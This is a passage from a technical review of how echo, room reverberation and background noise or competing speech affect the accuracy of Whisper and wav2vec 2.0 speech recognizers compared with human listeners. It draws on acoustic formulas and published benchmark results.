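$$\sqrt{1 + a^2 + 2a\cos(2\pi f \tau)}$$

An echo with $a = 0.5$ and a delay of 1 millisecond raises the amplitude to 1.5 times the original (+3.5 dB) at 1,000 and 2,000 Hz and halves it (−6 dB) at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. The voice sounds slightly hollow. Every speech sound receives the same pattern, so the echo adds nearly the same set of numbers to each column of Whisper's logarithmic spectrogram. A 6 dB dip lowers a value by 0.15. Cheap microphones also change the spectrum in a fixed way, and Whisper's web training audio presumably includes many recordings made with them.

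With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the peaks and dips are only 5 Hz apart, far too close for a 25-millisecond window to separate, so the echo shows up as a second sound. At an ordinary pace of about five syllables a second, the echo of each syllable overlaps the next one, as when the echo of "fif" in "fifteen" overlaps "teen". The echo has half the amplitude of the original syllable, making it 6 dB weaker, while many consonants are more than 6 dB weaker than the vowels around them.

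Shah and colleagues made their echoes with SoX, a command-line audio program, using an input gain of 0.8, an output gain of 0.9 and a decay of 0.3. According to a copy of the SoX manual on OpenNET, the decay is relative to the input gain, so the echo has 30% of the amplitude of the direct speech, or about 10 dB less. The four severity levels differ only in delay, so the echo is as strong after one second as after an eighth of a second. This may be why the benchmark's difficulty scores for echo hardly change with the delay.

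This setting does not reproduce the acoustics of a real room. Sound travels about 343 metres in a second, so a one-second echo would have to come from a wall about 170 metres away. If the microphone is a metre from the talker, spreading alone would make that echo about 50 dB weaker than the direct speech. The setting also leaves out reflections from nearby surfaces, the dense tail that follows them, and the way walls and furniture absorb some frequencies more than others. It imitates a faulty phone connection reasonably well but is a poor imitation of a room such as a kitchen.

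### How a room changes speech

To place speech in a room, software convolves it with a room impulse response (RIR), the sound the room returns to a microphone after one short click:

$$y[n] = \sum_{k} h[k]\,x[n-k]$$

Each value of the response $h$ adds a copy of the speech with its own delay and strength. The single echo above is the special case where only two values are nonzero. A response lasting 0.6 seconds has 9,600 values.

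The first part of the response is the direct sound, which travels straight from mouth to microphone and takes about 6 milliseconds to cover 2 metres. Early reflections from the table, the ceiling and the nearest walls follow. A reflection that travels 6 metres arrives about 12 milliseconds after the direct sound and is at least 9.5 dB weaker. Reflections in the first 50 milliseconds or so mostly overlap the speech sound that produced them and can even make speech easier to understand. The late tail comes next, made up of reflections that have bounced many times and merged into a smooth decay. The tail does the most damage because it carries the energy of one speech sound into the next.

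Reverberation time (RT60) is the time the sound takes to fade by 60 dB. If the fade is steady, the drop after $t$ seconds is

$$\Delta L = 60\,\frac{t}{\mathrm{RT60}} \ \text{dB}$$

Background noise usually hides the end of a real decay, so researchers fit a line to an earlier part and extend it. In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami adds up the energy remaining in the impulse response after each moment, fits a line to the part of that curve between 5 and 35 dB below its start, and extrapolates to a 60 dB drop.

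For an empty box-shaped room there is a rule of thumb, Sabine's formula, which Shah and colleagues used to label their simulated rooms:

$$\mathrm{RT60} \approx \frac{0.161\,V}{\alpha S}$$

$V$ is the volume in cubic metres, $S$ is the total surface area in square metres, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of sound energy that the surfaces absorb at each bounce. A room of 5 by 4 by 2.5 metres has a volume of 50 cubic metres and a surface area of 85 square metres. If the surfaces absorb 30% of the energy, RT60 is about 0.3 seconds. It is about 0.6 seconds at 15% absorption and about 0.9 seconds at 10%.

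Furnished rooms cover much the same range. In *Treble10* (Mullins, Götz and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten simulated rooms, RT60 runs from 0.19 seconds in a meeting room to 0.87 seconds in a living room. A room's surfaces affect its reverberation time more than its size does. A bedroom and a bathroom, each about 18 cubic metres, have RT60s of 0.22 and 0.77 seconds respectively.

The decay formula shows why these differences matter for speech. Suppose a vowel stops suddenly and the next consonant is 15 dB weaker, which is plausible for the second "f" in "fifteen".

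| RT60 | Vowel's tail after 50 ms | After 100 ms | After 200 ms | The "f" compared with the tail at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | −10 dB | −20 dB | −40 dB | 5 dB stronger |
| 0.6 s | −5 dB | −10 dB | −20 dB | 5 dB weaker |
| 0.9 s | −3.3 dB | −6.7 dB | −13.3 dB | 8.3 dB weaker |

In the first room the "f" is stronger than the vowel's tail. In the other two the tail covers the "f" and fills the short silence that normally comes before the "t". This comparison somewhat overstates the masking, because much of the energy of an "f" lies at high frequencies, where the vowel is weak.

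One test in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* removes a spoken number from the audio to see whether recognizers produce it anyway. Reverberation can leave some of the number's sound in the audio after the removed section, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the recognizer had memorized the text.

#### Distance from the microphone

The table assumes that nearly all the sound reaching the microphone is reflected, which is roughly true a few metres from a talker and false close up. The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) measures the balance between the two:

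$$\mathrm{DRR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{\text{direct}} h^2}{\sum_{\text{rest}} h^2}$$

Direct sound weakens by 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the reverberant level is about the same everywhere in a room. In the 50-cubic-metre room with an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, a standard formula for a source that radiates equally in all directions makes the two equal at about half a metre. The DRR is then about 14 dB for a phone held at 10 centimetres and about −12 dB for a smart speaker 2 metres away. (A real talker radiates more sound forwards, which adds a few decibels when they face the microphone.)

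A tenth of a second after the vowel stops, its reverberant tail is about 24 dB below the vowel in the phone recording and about 10 dB below it in the smart speaker recording. The "f" stays audible on the phone, but the tail masks it on the smart speaker, although the room and its RT60 are the same. A study that reports only the reverberation time therefore omits how loud the reverberation is relative to the direct speech.

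A third measure, clarity (C50), compares the energy in the first 50 milliseconds with the energy that arrives later, so early reflections count as useful. *Predicting word error rate for reverberant speech* (2019) describes earlier work in which C50 could predict how many speech sounds a system recognized correctly.

### Where room responses come from

To measure a room's impulse response, researchers play a test signal through a loudspeaker, record it elsewhere in the room and calculate the response from the two signals. They use long signals, such as a tone that sweeps through all frequencies, because a click contains little energy. *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset* (Szöke, Skácel and colleagues, 2018) describes the equipment and procedure in enough detail for others to copy. Measured responses capture the effects of everything in the room, but collecting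 them is slow. According to Mullins and colleagues, the 2018 dataset has around 1,400 responses from nine rooms, with the microphones confined to small areas.

**Image-source simulation.** A flat wall reflects sound as a mirror reflects light, so software can replace each reflection with a mirror-image talker behind the wall and calculate its delay and strength from the straight-line distance to the microphone. Images of images give the later bounces, up to a chosen number. The method is fast. *RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2025) used it to generate 50,000 responses for unfurnished, box-shaped rooms of up to 25 by 30 by 9 metres. The method treats sound as rays, which fails at low frequencies. At 100 Hz a sound wave is 3.4 metres long and bends around a sofa or the edge of a doorway instead of travelling in a straight line.

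Wave-based simulation solves the wave equation numerically, so it automatically accounts for the bending and interference of sound waves, but the computation required rises steeply with frequency. Mullins and colleagues therefore use it up to 5,000 Hz and switch to ray-based simulation above that.

Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, compared 72 measured responses from two rooms with three kinds of simulation of the same positions. They tested each version with two programs that remove reverberation from speech and one that estimates the talker's distance. For speech cleaned by a neural network, quality ratings in the wave-based simulation correlated at 0.92 with those in the measured rooms. The correlations for the two ray-based simulations were 0.68 and 0.28.

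Physics was not the only factor that favored the wave-based method in that comparison, since the weakest simulator also modeled the loudspeaker and wall materials more crudely. All the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells the wave-based software. None of the three programs transcribes speech, and the choice of simulator may matter less for recognizers, since Saini and colleagues found similar average error rates in a measured office and its simulated copy.

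SoX also has a reverb effect, separate from its echo effect. pdx-cs-sound's *Effects and Dynamics* lists the three main reverb settings as reverberance, high-frequency damping and room scale, each from 0 to 100. None is a time in seconds, so results at "reverberance 80" can't be compared directly with results at a given RT60. The effect cuts off the reverb tail at the end of the file unless the user adds silence there first.

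Even within Speech Robust Bench, the severity levels for simulated and measured rooms aren't directly comparable. Shah and colleagues grade simulated rooms by RT60 but measured ones by SRMR, a score that falls as reverberation gets stronger. At the third level, the simulated rooms average an RT60 of 0.99 seconds and the measured ones an SRMR of 4.1, and these may not be equally hard for a recognizer.

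### Whisper small in rooms of different kinds

In Goswami's *RIR-Mega-Speech*, reverberation raised Whisper small's word error rate by 2.50 points. The reverberant files come from a collection of 53,230 that Goswami made by convolving about 5,200 LibriSpeech sentences with about 5,000 of the simulated room impulse responses. Half of those files have an RT60 of 0.36 seconds or less, so the 2.50 points are mostly an average over rooms with fairly little reverberation.

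WER was about 6% in rooms with reverberation times of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and rose steadily to about 10% in rooms with times of 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. The WER ranges for those two groups did not overlap. Goswami assigned rooms to sentences at random, so the clean error rate should be near 5.2% in every group. By that estimate, reverberation added about 1 percentage point in the driest rooms and about 5 in the most reverberant ones. These figures are read from a chart, and each group contains different sentences.

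WER also varied with the balance between direct and reflected sound (DRR). It was close to the clean level above a DRR of 10 dB and climbed quickly below 0 dB. Most of the 25 utterances with the highest error rates, all above 50%, combined a long decay (RT60 over 0.8 seconds) with weak direct sound (DRR under −5 dB). Long decay and low DRR tend to occur together, so the trends don't separate their effects.

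When calculating DRR, Goswami counts only a 2.5-millisecond window around the first arrival as direct sound, so the early reflections that help speech count as reverberation. The values go down to −142 dB, which would mean that the reflections carried over 100 trillion times the energy of the direct sound. That can't happen in a real room, so the script probably picked the wrong moment as the first arrival in some cases. The chart of error rates starts at −10 dB, so these cases shouldn't affect it.

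Goswami listened to eight of the worst recordings. The errors included "sit" transcribed as "zit", "bat" as "bad", and missing unstressed words such as "the" and "to". The main difference between "s" and "z", and between "t" and "d", is whether the vocal cords vibrate. When a vowel's tail overlaps a consonant, it adds the sound of that vibration, so the consonant errors fit the mechanism in the decay table, though eight recordings are too few to confirm it.

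Goswami also adjusted the loudness of 500 of the reverberant recordings and then added white noise at 10 to 15 dB. WER rose from 8.00% to 30.95%, with a range of 27.22 to 34.87%. Goswami didn't test noise without reverberation, so the result doesn't separate the effect of noise alone from the combined effect of noise and reverberation.

### Five sizes of Whisper, in two versions

Goswami's other study, *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, compares five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 pairs, one room per sentence. Its numbers have serious problems, which limits its use as evidence on how model size affects resistance to reverberation. Goswami describes the room responses as real and measured, but they come from the RIR-Mega collection, which contains only simulated, box-shaped rooms.

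The February 2026 version reports a WER between 98.60% and 101.36% and a CER of 83 to 85% for every model on clean speech. Goswami attributes this to the lack of text normalization, and the figures support this explanation. LibriSpeech's transcripts are entirely in capitals, while Whisper writes mostly in lower case, so a case-sensitive comparison marks almost every word and letter wrong. Letters make up a little over four-fifths of English text when spaces are counted, which is about the reported CER.

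The same fault explains why the degradations in that version are so small, from 0.12 points for Whisper small to 1.07 for Whisper tiny. A word already counted as wrong adds no error when reverberation garbles or removes it, so almost only insertions, extra words that nobody spoke, can raise the error rate. Goswami argues that the comparison between models remains valid despite the high baseline, but that comparison mostly measures differences in insertions.

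The degradations of 2.31 to 15.50 points come from the later version, whose "WER" most likely counts utterances containing at least one mistake. That would also explain its clean score of 29% for large-v3, although the CER is only about 3% and other tests put the model's WER on clean LibriSpeech at roughly 2%. LibriSpeech utterances average about 20 words. If each word has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of utterances with a mistake is

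$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

Mistakes tend to cluster in difficult utterances, which would bring the share down a little.

In both versions, reverberation raised the reported error rate of all five models and hurt Whisper tiny the most. The ranking of the larger models differs between versions. In the February version, small and medium degraded least. In the later one, large-v3 degraded least by the "WER" column, but its CER rose by 1.44 points, compared with only 0.48 for medium.

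Large-v3 may have made mistakes in only a few more recordings, but severe ones, such as long stretches of invented text. Its 101.36% error rate on clean audio in the February paper supports this, since only inserted words can push the rate past 100%, but confirming it would require checking the recordings. Neither set of degradation figures gives the number of extra wrong words per hundred, and the February paper reports results by RT60 only in plots in an online repository. Shah and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of model size, having measured less degradation for Whisper large-v2 than for Whisper base.

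### wav2vec 2.0

*Comparison of Self-Supervised Speech Pre-Training Methods on Flemish Dutch* (2021) tests a wav2vec 2.0 large model in reverberation. The model was pre-trained on English audiobooks, and its output is fed to a separate Dutch recognizer. The researchers added reverberation to the test recordings by convolving them with measured impulse responses from the Aachen Impulse Response Database. They also made a copy with both reverberation and noise, at 5 to 15 dB.

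| Input to the recognizer | Clean WER | With reverberation | Degradation | With reverberation and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional spectral features | 15.10% | 28.36% | 13.3 points | 39.21% |
| wav2vec 2.0, no Dutch training | 14.71% | 27.12% | 12.4 points | 39.19% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on the original Dutch recordings | 12.43% | 22.60% | 10.2 points | 33.32% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned with added noise and reverberation | 12.13% | 18.08% | 6.0 points | 24.43% |

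Pre-training on audiobooks did little for robustness. Without Dutch training, the wav2vec 2.0 features had almost the same error rates as the conventional ones, and reverberation raised both by about 85%. Fine-tuning on the original recordings lowered every error rate, but reverberation still raised them by 82%. Only training on altered recordings reduced this increase substantially, to 49%, and it did not raise the error rate on clean speech.

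Reverberation and noise together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For the model fine-tuned on the original recordings, reverberation alone added 10.2 points and noise at 0 to 15 dB added 8.2. The combination added 20.9, even though its noise was milder. A far-field microphone normally picks up both, so testing with reverberation alone is likely to underestimate the harm in a real room.

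These percentages come from a Dutch system with an extra recognizer on top, so they don't transfer to the English wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints, which turn frames directly into letters. In Speech Robust Bench, room acoustics added several times as many errors for those checkpoints as for Whisper's larger models.

Chemudupati, Tahaei and colleagues (2023) compared two models closer in size, wav2vec 2.0 base (95 million parameters) and the English version of Whisper base (74 million), in a study of how well Whisper's internal representations work for speech tasks other than transcription. They froze both networks, trained small classifiers on their outputs and tested them on speech convolved with simulated room impulse responses.

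In recognizing spoken commands, wav2vec 2.0's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 64.4%, a relative drop of 33.0%, while Whisper's fell from 97.6% to 89.6%, a relative drop of 8.2%. Whisper also lost less in recognizing a speaker's intent (10.6% against 25.9%) and emotion (30.5% against 48.1%). None of these tasks is transcription, and Whisper's outputs came from its text decoder, which wav2vec 2.0 lacks. The gap was also much narrower in Speech Robust Bench, where reverberation and echo added about as many errors for Whisper base as for the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 large checkpoint, which is four times the size of Whisper base.

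## Background noise and background speech

In an echoing room, a vowel can linger and mask the consonant that follows. Background noise masks speech with sound from other sources, such as a fan, a television or the next table in a bar. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how strong the speech is relative to that noise, but two noises at the same SNR can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Words from background speech can also end up in the transcript.

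### Mixing noise at a chosen SNR

To reach a chosen SNR, the program multiplies the noise by a gain. If the speech has a power of 0.01, the noise clip has a power of 0.04 and the target is 5 dB, the gain is

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.04 \times 10^{0.5}}} \approx 0.28$$

Without scaling, the noise would be four times as powerful as the speech, an SNR of −6 dB. The program multiplies every noise sample by 0.28, which lowers the noise power to about 0.0032, a little under a third of the speech power, for an SNR of 5 dB.

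Some older tests set the noise level differently. Rajendran and Zou (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added random noise with a power of 1 to each audio sample with probability $\rho$, and reported $\rho$ as the severity. The noise is equally strong whether the talker is loud or quiet. For a recording with a power of 0.01, the SNR is $10\log_{10}(0.01/\rho)$, so adding noise to 1% of the samples gives 0 dB. Comparing their wav2vec 2.0 results with results at 10 or 20 dB requires knowing how loud each recording was.

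Studies that set an SNR differ on whether the speech power includes the pauses. Radford and colleagues used the signal power of each example. *Moonshine* (2024), a paper on a small recognizer for live transcription, describes removing the quiet sections first. Bleeck (2026), in *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer*, used a telecommunications standard for the level of active speech. The choice makes little difference for a fluent audiobook sentence, but it shifts the SNR by 7 dB for a one-second voice command in a five-second file.

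An SNR measured only during speech is still an average over loud and quiet sounds. Suppose the vowel in the second half of "fifteen" is 3 dB above the average speech level and the "f" before it is 15 dB weaker than the vowel. In steady noise at 5 dB SNR, the vowel is 8 dB above the noise and the "f" is 7 dB below it.

Noise in the pauses also affects recognizers, even though it covers no speech. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) measured how far added sound shifts the output of speech encoders and compared the shift with the difference between two takes of the same line. In five encoders pre-trained without transcripts, white noise, pink noise or a musical chord in the pauses caused a shift as large as that difference at 24 to 34 dB below the estimated background noise already in the recordings. Whisper's encoders were less sensitive, shifting that much at 4 to 18 dB below the background. A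 shift in the encoder's output doesn't necessarily change the transcribed words, so these figures don't measure error rates.

*Moonshine* reports SNRs of 9 to 17 dB, depending on the talker, for speech recorded over a tablet computer's fan noise during user tests. Tests at 0 dB are much harsher, though the SNR in a loud bar can be that low.

### Four kinds of noise

Noises differ in how they distribute their power over frequencies and over time, and in whether they contain words.

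| Noise | Power across frequencies | Gaps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Equal everywhere | None | None |
| Speech-shaped noise | Matches average speech | None | None |
| Pub noise | Mostly like speech, plus other sounds | Short and shallow | Occasional fragments |
| One competing talker | Like speech | Frequent and deep | Fully intelligible |

White noise masks speech most at high frequencies. In audio sampled at 16,000 Hz, its power is spread evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz, so half of it lies above 4,000 Hz, where speech has very little power. If 2% of the speech power is above 4,000 Hz and the overall SNR is 10 dB, the SNR there is about −4 dB. If 80% of the speech power is below 1,000 Hz, the SNR there is about 18 dB. Vowels therefore come through well, while "s" and "f", which depend on high frequencies, are masked. Speech-shaped noise at the same overall SNR is about 10 dB weaker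 than average speech at every frequency, so it masks "s" less and vowels more than white noise does.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, adding either white noise or pub noise to the speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the noise has a ten-thousandth of the power of the speech, many of the LibriSpeech models made fewer errors than Whisper. As the noise increased, their error rates rose faster than Whisper's, and below 10 dB in pub noise all 14 did worse than Whisper.

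Which model does better with everyday sounds in the background also depends on the speech. *A comparative analysis of pretrained Wav2Vec XLSR-53 and Whisper-Small models* added recordings of such sounds to Telugu speech from three sources and tested Whisper small and XLSR-53, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model. Whisper small had the lower WER on two sources (15.22% against 24.98%, and 13.33% against 18.40%), and XLSR-53 was slightly better on the third (11.65% against 12.98%).

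The wav2vec 2.0 design can also cope with natural noise given enough training. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) sorted real recordings by a model's estimate of their background noise. On the noisiest 1 to 5% of utterances, the 7-billion-parameter version with a text decoder had a character error rate of at most 10% in every language group. The version with a CTC layer stayed below 15% for languages with medium or large amounts of training data. These recordings have no clean versions for comparison, so the results don't show how much the noise increased the errors.

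### Masking, glimpses and competing words

Energetic masking occurs when the noise has more power than the speech at a given frequency and moment. The speech is then almost impossible to recover from Whisper's spectrogram, where each cell holds the logarithm of the combined power of speech and noise in one frequency band. If the noise in a cell is 10 dB stronger than the speech, the speech raises the total power by a factor of 1.1 on average. That is 0.4 dB, or 0.01 on Whisper's input scale, which is far smaller than the ordinary random variation of the noise. If the speech is 10 dB stronger, the noise changes the cell by the same 0.4 dB and does little harm.

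Noise that fluctuates leaves some cells nearly untouched. Hearing researchers call these pieces of speech glimpses, and listeners combine them to reconstruct words. If a competing talker pauses 30% of the time, the target speech is clean during those pauses, however loud the competitor is otherwise. With four independent talkers who each pause that often, all of them are silent together only 0.8% of the time ($0.3^4$), and with eight only 0.007%. Adding voices therefore makes the background resemble steady noise. The tests in *Quieter Than the Room* fit this account. As the background recordings grew louder, dense ones generally reduced the performance of eight encoders more than sparse ones did.

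*Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) tested Whisper in babble from eight talkers. Whisper's errors rose steeply as the SNR fell below about 5 dB. At −10 dB its character error rate was about 300%, so at least two thirds of the errors were insertions. The researchers' own model, trained to represent the talker's voice as well as the words, had an error rate of about 100% at the same SNR.

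Background speech can interfere with recognition for reasons that have little to do with its power. In people this is called informational masking, since an intelligible voice draws attention away from the target even when the target is easy to hear. Bleeck looked for a similar effect in wav2vec 2.0 base, using one English narrative at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB. The background was another English talker, that talker's speech made unintelligible, or steady speech-shaped noise. Bleeck made the speech unintelligible by randomizing its phase between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which keeps the overall power the same.

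Bleeck measured how undecided the recognizer's output layer was. For every 20-millisecond frame, the program leaves out the blank symbol, rescales the remaining 31 probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{31} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one symbol has all the probability and about 4.95 bits when all 31 are equally likely. At 20 dB it was about 0.16 bits with the intelligible talker and 0.11 with the steady noise, and scrambling the talker's words lowered it to the steady-noise value. At 0 dB the scrambled talker gave the higher entropy, about 0.85 bits compared with 0.67 for the intelligible one. Bleeck concludes that competing words cause the harm at high SNRs, but that at low SNRs the natural gaps in a voice help more than its words hurt.

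Low entropy can also mean that the recognizer is confidently transcribing the wrong talker, so part of the advantage at 0 dB may come from clear speech by the wrong person. The small penalty at 20 dB may come from faint background words that are audible in the narrator's pauses. Counting the wrong words and checking which talker they came from would settle this. One narrative is also a small sample.

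Neither Whisper nor wav2vec 2.0 has an input that specifies which voice to follow, so when two people talk at once, the tester has to decide what counts as the correct transcript. Recognizers don't always produce the same one. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), which tested systems on an archive of poetry recordings, suggests that they tend to capture a single speaker when voices overlap. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) instead found transcripts that mixed pieces of both talkers. Part of its human comparison comes from nine volunteers, who repeated the target voice almost perfectly when the voices came from different directions.

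*Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (2025) tested people and speech-based language models on questions about two or three recordings played at the same time. The larger models took in information from all the recordings at once far better than people did. This is useful for answering questions about a meeting, but in dictation it would put a neighbour's words into the text.

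### British listeners against wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British English listeners with the base and large sizes of both recognizers. They tested sentences spoken with and without a cotton face mask, in speech-shaped noise and in pub noise at several SNRs. The sentences came without context and their words were hard to predict, which limited how much the listeners or Whisper's decoder could gain by guessing.

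In the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, human listeners did better than every recognizer, including both sizes of wav2vec 2.0, except Whisper large-v3, the largest one tested. Whisper large-v3 beat the listeners in speech-shaped noise, with and without the mask, but only matched them in pub noise.

Radford and colleagues found Whisper's clearest lead over other recognizers in pub noise, but its lead over people vanished there. Both results can hold if people also do especially well in pub noise. Speech-shaped noise has no gaps to listen through and no voices to ignore, while pub noise has some of both, and people have a lifetime of practice with it. Patman and Chodroff's design doesn't separate these two factors, so this explanation is a guess.

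The listeners and recognizers also made different mistakes. People tended to write grammatical fragments and leave out what they had missed. In the hardest conditions wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, and Whisper tended to complete the sentence with wrong information.

A face mask muffles the higher frequencies, which noise also tends to cover, so its effect should be larger in noise, as it is for human listeners. Toscano and Toscano (2021), in *Effects of face masks on speech recognition in multi-talker babble noise*, tested four masks and found that accuracy fell by no more than 5.5% in weak babble. In strong babble, it fell by 2.8 to 18.2%, depending on the mask, and the surgical mask had no significant effect. A test of masked speech in quiet would largely miss this effect.

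### Scoring a recognizer with a hearing test

Audiologists have a standard way to measure how well someone hears in noise, the Quick Speech-in-Noise test (QuickSIN). As *Cortical-brainstem interplay during speech perception in older adults* describes it, the listener hears six sentences with five keywords each against babble from four talkers. The SNR drops by 5 dB per sentence, from 25 dB to 0 dB. Since each 5 dB step contains five keywords, every correct keyword is worth 1 dB. For $K$ correct keywords out of 30, the SNR at which the person gets half of them right is

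$$\mathrm{SNR}_{50} = 27.5 - K$$

Adults with normal hearing need about 2 dB, and subtracting this from a listener's score gives an "SNR loss" of $25.5 - K$, where $K$ is the number of keywords repeated correctly. Someone who repeats 24 keywords needs 3.5 dB and has a loss of 1.5 dB. *Auditory discrimination in aging bilinguals vs. monolinguals with and without hearing loss* gives the usual bands as no loss up to 3 dB, mild loss from 3 to 7 dB and moderate loss from 7 to 15 dB.

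Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* places modern recognizers between normal and mildly impaired at recognizing speech in noise. With a mild loss, a listener needs speech to be 3 to 7 dB stronger than a typical listener does, which is two to five times the power. The recognizers learned from "millions of hours of unsupervised training data", whereas the wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints used tens of thousands of hours and Whisper learned from audio with transcripts. The range is therefore better read as describing recent recognizers in general than either family.

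SNR loss also varied widely among people in *Cortical-brainstem interplay*, from −0.25 to 2.5 dB in listeners with normal hearing and from −2.5 to 8.5 dB in those with hearing loss. A recognizer with the clinical label "mildly impaired" would thus outperform some people and do much worse than others.

### Newer comparisons with people

Recent studies disagree on whether the best Whisper models recognize speech in noise better than people do, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in test material and scoring. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) used sentences from hearing diagnosis and measured the SNR at which a listener recognizes half the words. On unpredictable US-English sentences, with speech and noise coming from the same direction, the largest Whisper model performed like a listener with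 mild hearing impairment. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German, and in reverberant rooms it was at least 5.9 dB worse than that of human listeners. From the difference between the languages, they also estimate that the model could outperform people with normal hearing on US English without reverberation.

de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, found a clear lead for Whisper. They asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings with noise at −2.5 to 10 dB and ran several recognizers on the same files. They also tested the recordings after noise-removal software had processed them. The scores are word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER, with anything below zero counted as zero.

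| Listener or recognizer | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, then cleaned by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| Whisper base, English-only | 97.0% | 85.9% | 82.1% |
| Whisper base, multilingual | 97.4% | 85.4% | 83.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% |

wav2vec 2.0 lost 25.9 points to the noise, Whisper large-v3 turbo 4.0 and the listeners 9.5. The last column comes from the noise remover with the best recognition scores, a program called NCSN++M. It helped wav2vec 2.0 by 10.9 points and hurt everyone else. The noisy recordings therefore still held much of the speech that wav2vec 2.0 had missed. de Oliveira and colleagues think that Whisper did worse on cleaned audio because its training included plenty of noisy recordings but few with the distortions that such software leaves behind.

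The human score may be somewhat low because participants had to type out recordings that averaged 11 seconds and contained several loosely related sentences. Even with clean audio, they got 4.9% of the words wrong, though being able to replay the recordings would have helped them. Counting negative accuracies as zero raises Whisper's score, since it sometimes repeated itself so often that its accuracy on one recording was −2,061%. When negative accuracies were kept, the correlation between human scores and those of the English-only Whisper base model on individual recordings fell from 0.82 to 0.32.

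Harder noise narrows or reverses the gap. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played 40 Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft to 20 sighted listeners, 10 blind listeners and 10 listeners with hearing loss, who took off their hearing aids. The participants could replay each sentence as often as they liked. These are their word error rates and Whisper's:

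| SNR | Blind listeners | Sighted listeners | Whisper | Listeners with hearing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 dB | 2% | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| +5 dB | 5% | 12% | 15% | 35% |
| −5 dB | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| −10 dB | 15% | 40% | 45% | 75% |

Aldholmi concludes that under heavy noise the recognizers performed like the listeners with hearing loss. The table supports a different reading, because Whisper stayed within 5 points of the sighted listeners at every level and did not differ significantly from them in the statistical test. Some of the figures also conflict, because at −10 dB the paper gives Whisper a WER of 25% on commands and 20% on questions, which cannot average 45%. The order of the groups is therefore more trustworthy than the exact values.

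Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners on English spoken by non-native speakers. However, the wording of its transcripts differed substantially from that of the listeners' transcripts, most of all at low SNRs.

### Background speech in another language

People usually find a foreign language in the background less disruptive than their own. *A one-man bilingual cocktail party* found that listeners understood English sentences less well against English babble than against Mandarin babble. The same person recorded the target and the background, so differences between voices can't explain the result. English speakers who knew no Mandarin benefited more from the switch to Mandarin babble than Mandarin speakers did, which suggests that background speech is disruptive partly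 because listeners understand it.

The benefit also appears when the target and background speech are more alike. *The role of foreign accent and short-term exposure in speech-in-speech recognition* found that Dutch listeners followed Dutch speech more easily when the background voices had a German accent. But a background in another language doesn't always help. In *Let's All Speak Together!*, listeners identified French words better against Irish babble than against French babble at an SNR of −5 dB, but Italian babble interfered about as much as French. The common explanation is the target–masker linguistic similarity hypothesis, which holds that background speech is harder to ignore the closer its language is to the target's.

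No controlled study appears to have tested whether Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 shows the same effect, and the human results don't necessarily carry over. The English wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints can output only English letters and have no language setting. Any foreign speech the network picked up would come out as strings of English letters, which would count as insertions. Whisper was trained to transcribe nearly a hundred languages, so it may behave more like the bilingual listeners, who benefited less from a change of language.

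Unless the user sets the language, Whisper detects it from the first 30 seconds of a recording and applies it to the rest. If someone in the background speaks a different language before the main talker begins, Whisper could detect the wrong language. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Language detection does fail in other circumstances. In Radford and colleagues' tests, the best Whisper model identified the language correctly in 80.3% of clean recordings of read sentences, across the 82 languages that overlapped with its training data. In *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (2025), Whisper misidentified whispered English from Singapore as Malay in over 90% of cases, although there was no second language in the background. de Oliveira and colleagues fixed the language to English in all their tests to avoid such mistakes in noise.

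Setting the language in advance creates a different risk. *CAST* (2026), a television captioning system, runs Whisper large-v3 with the language set to English, and its developers warn that foreign speech can then be transcribed as plausible English words. The system therefore checks the language of each stretch of speech before transcribing it. The Whisper base model accepts a stretch if it gives English a probability above 0.8, which settled 93.5% of 9,842 decisions, and larger models check the rest. This works when the languages are spoken in turn, but when a foreign voice is heard underneath an English one, the check can only keep or discard both together.

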